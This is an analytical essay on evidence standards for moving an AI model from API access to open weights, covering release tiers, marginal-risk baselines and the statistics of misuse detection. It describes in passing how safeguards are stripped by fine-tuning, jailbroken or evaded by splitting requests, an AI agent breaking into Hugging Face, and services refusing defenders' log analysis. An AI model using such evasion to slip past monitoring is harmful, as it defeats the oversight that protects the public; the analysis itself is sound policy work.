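# Evidence standards for moving an AI model from API access to open weights

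## Hosted access, open weights and the decision between them

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Under the main alternative, hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Some developers offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. A developer can shut down a hosted service quickly, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. This raises the question of what the law should require a developer to show before it publishes them.

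The time between hosted access and open weights can be short. It was ten days for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company was already promising to release the weights by 27 July, and it met that date, according to Chang (2026) in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

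### What weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, runs a long calculation on them and turns the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers inside that calculation. Training sets them by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's predictions fit its training data. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's release announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*. At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, so the product of a very expensive training process would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

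Anyone who has the weights file can also change it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which alters its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of clinical notes. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which is possible because its tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the cost and effort of such changes as minimal and adds that users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident.

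"Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source". *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) explains that for a model to count as open source, the developer should also publish the code, adequately document the training data and attach a permissive licence. Few developers do all of this. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition requires. The distinction matters less here than elsewhere, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

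Model weights are not enough without the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight high-end graphics processors, or about $200,000 up front. K3 has roughly seven times as many weights. But people can rent processors by the hour, and developers often release smaller versions that run on a personal computer. Hardware costs probably keep casual users from running the largest models, but they are a weak barrier to a group with money.

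### What a provider controls, and what it gives up

Most of the controls of hosted access were used within three weeks in June 2026. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic also kept customers' data for thirty days so its staff could study attempts to get around the safeguards.

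Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot. The order stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

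Had Anthropic published the weights on 9 June, the same order would have achieved very little. It is worth going through the controls one at a time:

- Filters such as classifiers are separate programs on the provider's servers. Someone who runs the model at home has no need to install them.
- Logs record requests that reach the provider. Requests to a private copy never do.
- An account ban works only on people who need an account.
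- Updates become optional. The developer can publish a safer version, and anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.
- Withdrawal shrinks to taking down a download link.

Two weak restraints remain after a developer publishes a model's weights. The model keeps its trained refusals until someone removes them by fine-tuning. The developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it has to find out about a breach before it can enforce the licence. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military work despite licence terms that prohibited this.

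After a model's weights are published, the filters and logs on the developer's hosted version offer little reassurance, because the users a developer would most want to monitor have the most reason to leave. Many people will keep using the hosted version because it is easier, and the safeguards will still work for them.

Hosted access is not safe in itself. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that unlocks a range of blocked behaviour) for models like Fable 5. But a hosted provider has the chance to notice and respond.

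### The tiers in between

Developers can choose from more than two levels of access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges systems announced between 2018 and 2022 along six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, API access, downloadable, and fully open, including data and code. At the more open levels, outsiders can study a system more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over what they do with it. The scheme predates most of the current debate, and a slightly different version is more useful for deciding whether to publish weights. That version omits the fully closed level and adds a separate one for hosted fine-tuning.

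| Release tier | What users can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Chosen organisations use the model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Log, filter, ban, update, withdraw |
| Public hosted access | Anyone with an account sends requests | The same, over a much larger crowd |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train the model on their own data, on the provider's servers | The same, and inspect the training data too |
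| Gated download | Approved applicants receive the weights under an agreement | Turn applicants down, enforce the agreement |
| Open weights | Anyone downloads, runs, changes and shares the model | Publish new versions, enforce a licence |

Thinking Machines, an American developer, sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker. Customers bring their own data and training methods, and the weights stay on the company's machines. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company acknowledges that this allows worse misuse than ordinary API access, but it considers the risk lower than that of publishing the weights because the provider can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and cut people off.

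Gated download is a compromise between hosted access and open weights, but it is less secure than it looks because the developer relies on every approved user not to share the file. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for this reason, though she thinks it still poses some obstacle. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that each new recipient increases the risk of a leak and makes it harder to trace. Leaks can also cut short a purely hosted stage. Stability AI opened hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

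People often call movement through these tiers "staged release". OpenAI used the phrase in 2019 for publishing its GPT-2 model in successively larger sizes, but it now mostly means gradually widening hosted access without releasing the weights at the end, as the online essay *Staged release* observes. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the version relevant here, in which a developer first offers API access, then releases the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Their catalogue doesn't specify how a developer could establish that the risk is minimal, because it describes safety measures without prescribing when to use them.

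### Why publication is final

A provider that regrets giving the public hosted access to its model can restrict that access again by switching off fine-tuning or returning to a short list of vetted partners. This does not undo harm that users have already done, but it ends the access that made the harm possible. The damage from a mistake under hosted access is therefore roughly limited to what happens before somebody notices and acts. With open weights, noticing does not help much, and the damage can continue for as long as the model remains useful to the people misusing it.

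Gated download falls between hosted access and open weights. The developer can demand that recipients delete their copies, but this works only if all of them are honest and none has had a break-in, because a single leak has the same effect as releasing the weights openly.

Few people dispute that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, or that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models whose signers include Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, concedes both points.

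Keeping weights private, by contrast, leaves the choice open. A developer that withholds them in March can still publish them in June, perhaps because defenders have fixed the weaknesses that worried it, although the months of lost use can't be recovered. This asymmetry is a good reason to want some evidence before publication, but how much depends partly on what people lose while they wait.

### What people lose when weights stay private

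Research is the best-documented loss when a model is available only through an API. Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned well-known open models and found 258 describing work that required the weights. They sorted researchers' uses of language models into eight kinds. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model to run on cheaper machines and merging it with another. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly needed the weights, and prompting did not. Some of the research that depends on weights is safety research. Thinking Machines notes that scientists know how shallow trained refusals are because they could take open models apart.

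Open weights also allow private, local use. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff first tried using commercial services to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but these blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Another advantage of a local copy is that nobody else can change it or turn it off, as the June shutdown illustrated. About a hundred cybersecurity leaders protested that the shutdown had taken the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

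The open letter's signers also cite adaptation and competition, since firms can fit a model to their own work without training one from scratch and can change suppliers without losing what they have built. Mozilla's examples are more modest and perhaps more persuasive. For instance, farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

It is much less clear whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The signers say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good but doubts that the defensive argument holds everywhere. Its example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells hosted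 access and many of the signers sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. The Hugging Face case doesn't settle the question, because although the defender needed open weights, the company never learned whether the attacker was also using an open model.

The loss from withholding a model also depends on what else people can download. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability (cited in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If people can already download a comparable model, keeping another one private does little to reduce either the benefits or the dangers. The decision is hardest for models well ahead of anything available, because the benefit and danger of publishing them are greatest.

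### What should permit the last step

Developers have no common standard for this decision. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Thinking Machines is interested in releasing models in stages, but says it has not yet settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. A law would have to specify what evidence someone must present before a model can be published.

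There are three main candidates for the evidence standard. The first is a clean record, in which the public has used the hosted model for some time and the provider's telemetry (its records of prompts, outputs, accounts and classifier alerts) contains no serious misuse. The second is evaluations, in which testers measure what the model can do in dangerous fields, preferably after training its safeguards away. The third and simplest is elapsed time, a fixed number of months between first hosted access and publication of the weights, during which defenders can prepare and other models may catch up. A law could also require a combination of these.

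The evidence will sometimes be inconclusive, and the law needs a burden of proof to determine who loses when it is. If the developer carries the burden, it must keep the weights private when test results are unclear, but if the government carries it, the developer may release them. Much of the public argument is about who should carry this burden, even when nobody uses the term. The open letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would require those who want restrictions to prove their case. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only on credible evidence that its risks can be managed, which puts the burden on the developer.

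The standard of proof is separate from the burden of proof. It sets how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win, anywhere from a plausible case to near certainty. Because the two interact, a law that makes developers prove safety but accepts any plausible case could allow more models to be released than a law that makes the government prove danger but accepts a reasonable suspicion.

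## What would have to be shown before weights are released

A burden of proof means little unless the law specifies what must be proved. "This model is safe to publish" is too vague because people use it to mean at least four different things, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

### Four claims behind the word "safe"

- Total risk is below a fixed limit. This counts all the harm that the model would help people do, even if another model would have helped them just as well.
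- Added risk is small. This counts only the difference between the harm to expect if the developer publishes the weights and the harm to expect if it doesn't.
- Benefits outweigh risks. The added harm may be large, provided that the gains from publication are larger.
- Society's defences are ready. Software companies, laboratories and public authorities can prevent or absorb the misuse that publication would make possible.

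*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple formula for total risk, though that risk is very hard to measure. The paper calculates the expected yearly harm from each route of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the damage from a success. It then adds up the routes, subtracts the harm that attackers would do without any AI, and multiplies the result by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for public hosted access and lower for restricted access. For open weights it can be above 1, because people can copy the model, fine-tune it and strip out its safeguards.

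Suppose a model on a public API adds $300 million a year in expected cybercrime losses, and the limit is $500 million. If open weights double those losses to $600 million, releasing them would exceed the limit even though API access does not. The doubling is an invented figure, but there is no well-founded one to replace it. Anterola and colleagues describe their factors as illustrative and consider their evidence weakest on how much the type of release matters. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a numerical limit.

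Developers mostly avoid this calculation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that they usually set limits on capability (what a model can do) and treat these as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest an international capability limit that would prohibit publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. A capability limit is easier to check than a harm limit, but it doesn't account for how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do.

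Added risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) also prefer measuring added risk for dangers that AI makes worse rather than creates, such as cyberattacks. But they want the increase expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart-attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark-attack deaths.

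A developer that justifies a release by its benefits should count only those that hosted access can't provide, such as private use and research on the model's internals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, says the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues want a cost-benefit analysis for each release, but they would not publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, whatever the benefits.

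Better defences reduce P or h in the formula. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can rehearse their response to a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related harms. The claim is also hard for a developer to prove, because most of the relevant facts are about organisations it doesn't control.

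### One model, different verdicts

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Although the model is now old, its test results show how some of the four claims can hold while others fail. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge and troubleshooting skill for dangerous work in biology. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

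These results are fairly good evidence that the added risk was small, because people could already download models of similar ability. The added risk may not have been zero, since OpenAI's own report concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

Under a fixed limit, whether a model passes depends on where the limit is set. OpenAI reported that even the versions of gpt-oss-120b it had fine-tuned for misuse stayed below its threshold for high capability. A more cautious regulator might set the limit ten points below expert performance, to allow for better training methods later. gpt-oss-120b would then fail, and so would the DeepSeek and Moonshot models in comparison with which its added risk looked small.

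The scores can't show whether the other two claims are true, because they don't measure what researchers and businesses would gain from the weights or whether DNA suppliers were screening their orders. A law that required only "evidence of safety" would let each developer choose whichever claim its model satisfied.

### How to estimate added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for estimating added risk. The paper tries out this six-step method on two kinds of misuse: finding security flaws in software automatically, and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

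1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. People who hunt for software flaws range from lone hackers to states. The makers of sexual images are typically individuals or online groups, and they often target people they know.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws. People had also long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 of them.
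3. Establish what defences exist without open models. Software companies use several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws. Online platforms can take down known images, but the software for making them is already widespread.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. For sexual images the evidence was clear, because people were fine-tuning open models to depict particular individuals and sharing the results with non-experts.
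5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. They can use language models to find and fix flaws themselves. Image models are harder to contain because many run on a phone or laptop, though authorities can still act against people who distribute the images or models tailored to produce them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis of software flaws assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve.

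Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six could not establish by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't mean they were wrong.

Their conclusion about software flaws would need to be re-examined today. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Mythos Preview was not an open model, but Thinking Machines cites it to ask what would happen if everyone could download a similar model. More generally, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still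 consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that, even when every step is followed, the method can't be used to weigh the added benefits against the added risk and leaves out what people lose when weights stay private. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A developer could therefore prove that releasing the weights adds little risk without proving that release is worthwhile.

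The answer also depends heavily on the baseline, the situation against which the developer compares publication. For a model already available through an API, the obvious baseline is continued API access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted access is safe, since its safeguards can fail too. But the baseline should also include other models that people can download, and the main objection to claims of added risk is based on those models.

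### When each release becomes the next baseline

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises expected harm by no more than 5% above its current level. If expected harm starts at 100 and each release raises it by the full 5%, it will reach about 163 after ten releases, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. The permitted increase also grows, from 5 points for the first release to almost 8 for the tenth.

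If the regulator instead fixes the baseline at the starting level and allows a total rise of 20%, the fourth release exceeds the limit.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines for measuring a model's marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which one they used. Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, reject comparisons with previous open-weight releases as a "slippery slope".

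Competition can make the problem worse. GovAI reports that some companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies might even apply this to models they only expect competitors to release, so that each acts recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* puts the objection more bluntly. It imagines a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic, and argues that other laboratories being careless too would not make that acceptable. A comment on the post starts another example, with three AI developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Together they make a disaster 99.2% likely. With only two of them, it would be 96% likely, so each can truthfully claim to add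 only 3.2 percentage points.

There are three replies to the objection, and they have different implications for the law.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defends attention to added risk because it keeps interventions proportionate. If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one prevents little harm but still denies researchers and businesses its benefits. A model that truly duplicates an existing one adds no risk, and neither do ten of them. But tests probably can't reliably distinguish a 0% increase in risk from a 5% increase, so a series of models that all look "comparable to existing ones" could still raise the risk.

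The arithmetic also assumes that defences never improve. If better defences cut expected harm by 5% after each release, expected harm after ten releases would be about 97.5, slightly below where it started. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this in their fifth step. But someone would have to show that defences had improved, which again raises the problem of measuring society's readiness.

The third reply is to keep the comparison and add a fixed limit. The 2025 safety report recommends settling on a stable level of tolerable risk, so that small increases can't accumulate indefinitely. This is the most convincing reply, though it can be unfair to later developers. Once earlier releases have used up most of the permitted risk, the next developer may have to keep its weights private because of models that other companies published. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by exempting near-duplicates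 and applying the limit to models that make something new possible.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed limit with society's readiness. It covers only open-weight models near the frontier of capability and was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

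The framework has four dimensions. Deployment environment (E) covers where people run the model and what oversight exists there. Threat source (T) covers who or what could trigger the harm, including attackers, human error and faults in the model. Enabling capability (C) is what the model can do that would make a harmful plan work. Societal resilience (R) is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. This is an overall judgement, and the framework provides no formula for combining the dimensions.

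The same capability crosses a threshold sooner under open release because the other dimensions change:

- The provider no longer controls the environment, which could be anything from a hospital to an unregulated personal project.
- An open release reaches everyone, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. These groups also help one another, since a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload a version that ordinary users simply download.
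- Testers can assess a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place. For an open model, they have to consider the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced group could bring out by fine-tuning.

A test score that is acceptable for API access may be too high for open weights. Resilience can partly offset the added risk, because open weights also help defenders build their own tools. Tse and colleagues think that this lowers the overall risk only if defences spread and improve faster than attackers gain from the models.

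The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights with documentation and some follow-up. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as gated access, or API access while the developer decides whether to publish. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a specified red line, for example in biology or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends the release. If the crossing is discovered after publication, the only remaining responses are measures taken in the wider world.

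A model's weights may be exactly the same before and after it moves from API access to public release, so something else has to justify the move. Testers may have learned that the model is less dangerous than they feared, or the developer may have retrained it. Otherwise, either defences must have improved or comparable models must have become available. A law could require the developer to identify which of these happened and provide evidence for it.

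Z.AI's own release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 followed roughly this path. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then the company widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. The framework's short account of the case doesn't specify what result would have stopped publication, so it is unclear whether the model had to pass the evaluations or only undergo them.

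Tse and colleagues use comparisons with existing models to decide how much scrutiny a release needs, with outside audits for models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter checks for those well below it. To address accumulating risk, they also want developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases should change the threshold.

### Tiers, stages and the missing evidence

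Özcan and colleagues would base a model's openness on how much safety its developer can demonstrate. Under their scheme, most models could remain open. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value could go to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank gives vetted scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment without receiving the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model. Özcan and colleagues accept that this might eventually leave most of the world without access to some models.

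Özcan and colleagues point to the safety case, a format that the UK's AI Security Institute has promoted, as a way to decide which tier a model belongs in. A safety case consists of a precise claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. Writing one would at least force a developer to choose among the four claims. But Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to safety institutes and outside experts, so their scheme specifies the form of the evidence but not how good it has to be. They do say that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that open models are safe.

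Thinking Machines would instead default to the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, considering both the model and the world it would be released into. Each stage is meant to improve that assessment. Defenders get early access to find and fix weaknesses, and some can then fine-tune the model to build protective tools. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals, and the public gets monitored access before the weights are released. The stages don't automatically end in release, and a model that the company withholds now may become safer to release later.

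The company acknowledges a tension in this plan. Defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but every expansion of access also brings in more people who might misuse them. Moving slowly also has a drawback, because what defenders learn from one model may be out of date when the next arrives.

Thinking Machines based its decision to publish its own model, Inkling, mainly on added risk. Because Inkling was not at the frontier, the company asked whether releasing its weights would add materially to the danger from existing open models. After internal, external and adversarial fine-tuning tests, it concluded that the release probably would not. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful capabilities easier to use. This approach is reasonable for a single model behind the frontier, but it uses the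 post-AI baseline that worries Alaga and Chen, and Thinking Machines expects to need a different approach as its models become more capable.

Thinking Machines describes its plan as a high-level framework rather than a complete standard for release. It still leaves open what evidence each step requires, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes in a model's capability or accessibility should halt progress, and how to measure whether the world is ready. Özcan and colleagues and the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework don't fully answer these questions either. Thinking Machines expects monitored public access to help reveal the misuse that might appear once the controls are gone. This assumes that people's behaviour on a monitored service is a useful guide to what they would do with a private copy.

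## What a clean record in hosted use proves

How well a clean record in hosted use supports the claim that publishing a model's weights is safe depends on how the provider looks for misuse and how much of it the provider would normally find. A model might go six months without a serious incident because few people tried to misuse it. But the provider may also have missed the misuse, its filters may have stopped it, or people who wanted to misuse the model may have gone elsewhere.

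### How providers find misuse

Most detection starts with automated classifiers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reprints OpenAI's description of how it policed GPT-4. Classifiers flagged content that might break the rules, and OpenAI warned, suspended or banned users who kept sending it. Human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right content, and staff investigated odd patterns in API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. Google lists similar controls for its Gemini models: classifiers, protections inside the model and closing malicious accounts.

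A single alert can start a long investigation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed experiments that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators continued investigating after the block because the work was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Anthropic's model, Claude, from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

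Other leads come from outside the service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement team. Google also draws on the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026), so it sometimes sees an attack from the victim's side. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger Russian operation built around a supposed think tank in Israel.

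Classifiers have trouble detecting misuse when each request looks innocent on its own. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

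Reviewing whole accounts helps with cases like these, but only if the provider has kept the conversations. The chikungunya platform hid its traffic behind a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store what customers send.

### What threat reports leave out

Several providers publish threat reports, which are the best public evidence of what monitoring finds, but these are collections of cases and nobody can calculate a misuse rate from them. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. These were only some of the banned accounts, chosen because they had enough detail to classify the techniques involved. Most of the cases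 in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams and covert influence campaigns, which could reflect how people most often misuse ChatGPT, what OpenAI is best at finding or what it thought worth publishing.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk, and the share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They attribute the rise mainly to a real change in what attackers ask for, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

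Even a complete count of known cases would leave out a good deal:

- Misuse that nobody noticed. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk attackers often look ordinary in the type and number of techniques they use.
- The parts of an operation that happen elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, or always to one AI model. In a Russian campaign in Latin America, people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for produced much of a front organisation's research themselves, Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported.
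- What happens after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days.
- The number of people using the model. A hundred incidents among a thousand users would be alarming, while the same number among a hundred million might not be.

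Outsiders usually can't get that last figure. Wan and colleagues scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators of transparency, and they averaged only 25% of the available points for usage data. None published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lacked some of this information because their customers run the services that end users see. Anthropic did better than most by publishing an analysis of a million conversations.

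These reports show that any popular model will attract some misuse, so a record with no incidents would suggest that the provider wasn't looking for them. A law that relied on a clean record would have to define "clean" as free of serious incidents, and also define "serious".

### The arithmetic of zero incidents

Google (2026) announced in February that it hadn't observed direct attacks on frontier models or AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are well-resourced hackers often backed by governments. Statistics can put a limit on what a statement like this rules out.

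Suppose each account on a service independently has the same probability p of belonging to someone who seriously misuses the model. The chance that none of n accounts belongs to a misuser is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. If a provider would catch every misuser and has caught none among n accounts, it can therefore be 95% confident that the misuse rate is below about 3/n, or three in a million for a million accounts.

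Because no provider catches every misuser, the calculation must include the fraction d that it detects. The chance that a given account produces a detected case is then p × d, and the upper limit on the misuse rate becomes 3/(nd). With a million accounts and a detection rate of 10%, the limit is 30 in a million, so a clean record is compatible with about 30 serious misusers. A direct calculation gives nearly the same answer. If each misuser has a 90% chance of escaping detection, the chance that 28 of them all escape is 0.9²⁸, or about 5%.

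With ten million accounts instead of a million, the limit on the *rate* would be ten times lower, but about 30 misusers could still be hiding among them. That number is roughly 3/d, where d is the detection rate, so only better detection reduces it. It is about 6 at a detection rate of 50% and about 300 at 1%.

The number of accounts matters more when a developer extrapolates from a small trial to a large release. If a trial has 10,000 accounts, no incidents and a detection rate of 10%, the upper limit on the misuse rate is 0.3%. If a million people then download the weights and resemble the people in the trial, the clean record is consistent with as many as 3,000 misusers.

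Real accounts aren't independent, however. According to Anthropic, a campaign by Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak. Another account, used to draft a grant application for research on smallpox-like viruses, turned out to belong to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. The number of accounts can therefore be much higher or lower than the number of people the provider has observed.

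Shared blind spots are a worse problem because the calculation assumes that each misuser has an independent 10% chance of getting caught. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the monitoring always recognises a certain type of attack and a 90% chance that it never does. The average detection rate is still 10%, but there is a 90% chance that a thousand such attackers would all go unnoticed, so a clean record would set no useful upper limit on misuse.

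What a clean record proves depends on d, the detection rate, which a provider can't work out from its logs alone because it doesn't know which cases it missed. Outside testers could estimate d by posing as attackers on the live service. If the provider caught 10 of 100 test accounts, the detection rate for attackers like the testers would probably be between 5% and 18%. A cheaper method is to check what share of the cases reported by outsiders the provider had already found. Both methods can overestimate d if the cases they use are easier to spot than typical misuse.

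Amateur attackers are probably easier to detect than experts. Anthropic regards open malicious intent as a sign of low sophistication, since skilled actors can make their requests look like legitimate research. An average detection rate would hide this difference. A provider might catch half of all amateur fraudsters but only 2% of expert attackers. A record showing no expert attackers would then be compatible with about 150 of them having gone undetected.

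### How far silence should change a suspicion

The upper limit applies to the number of misusers. A regulator also has to decide how likely the model is to be dangerous, meaning that publishing its weights would cause serious harm. A clean record should lower that probability, and the regulator has to judge by how much.

Let q be the probability that a dangerous model would have produced a detected incident during the hosted period. If a safe model never produces one, a clean record multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1 − q. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If q is 0.2, a clean record lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is a probability of 0.2/1.2, or about 17%.

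| Chance that a dangerous model would have been caught (q) | Suspicion after a clean record, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
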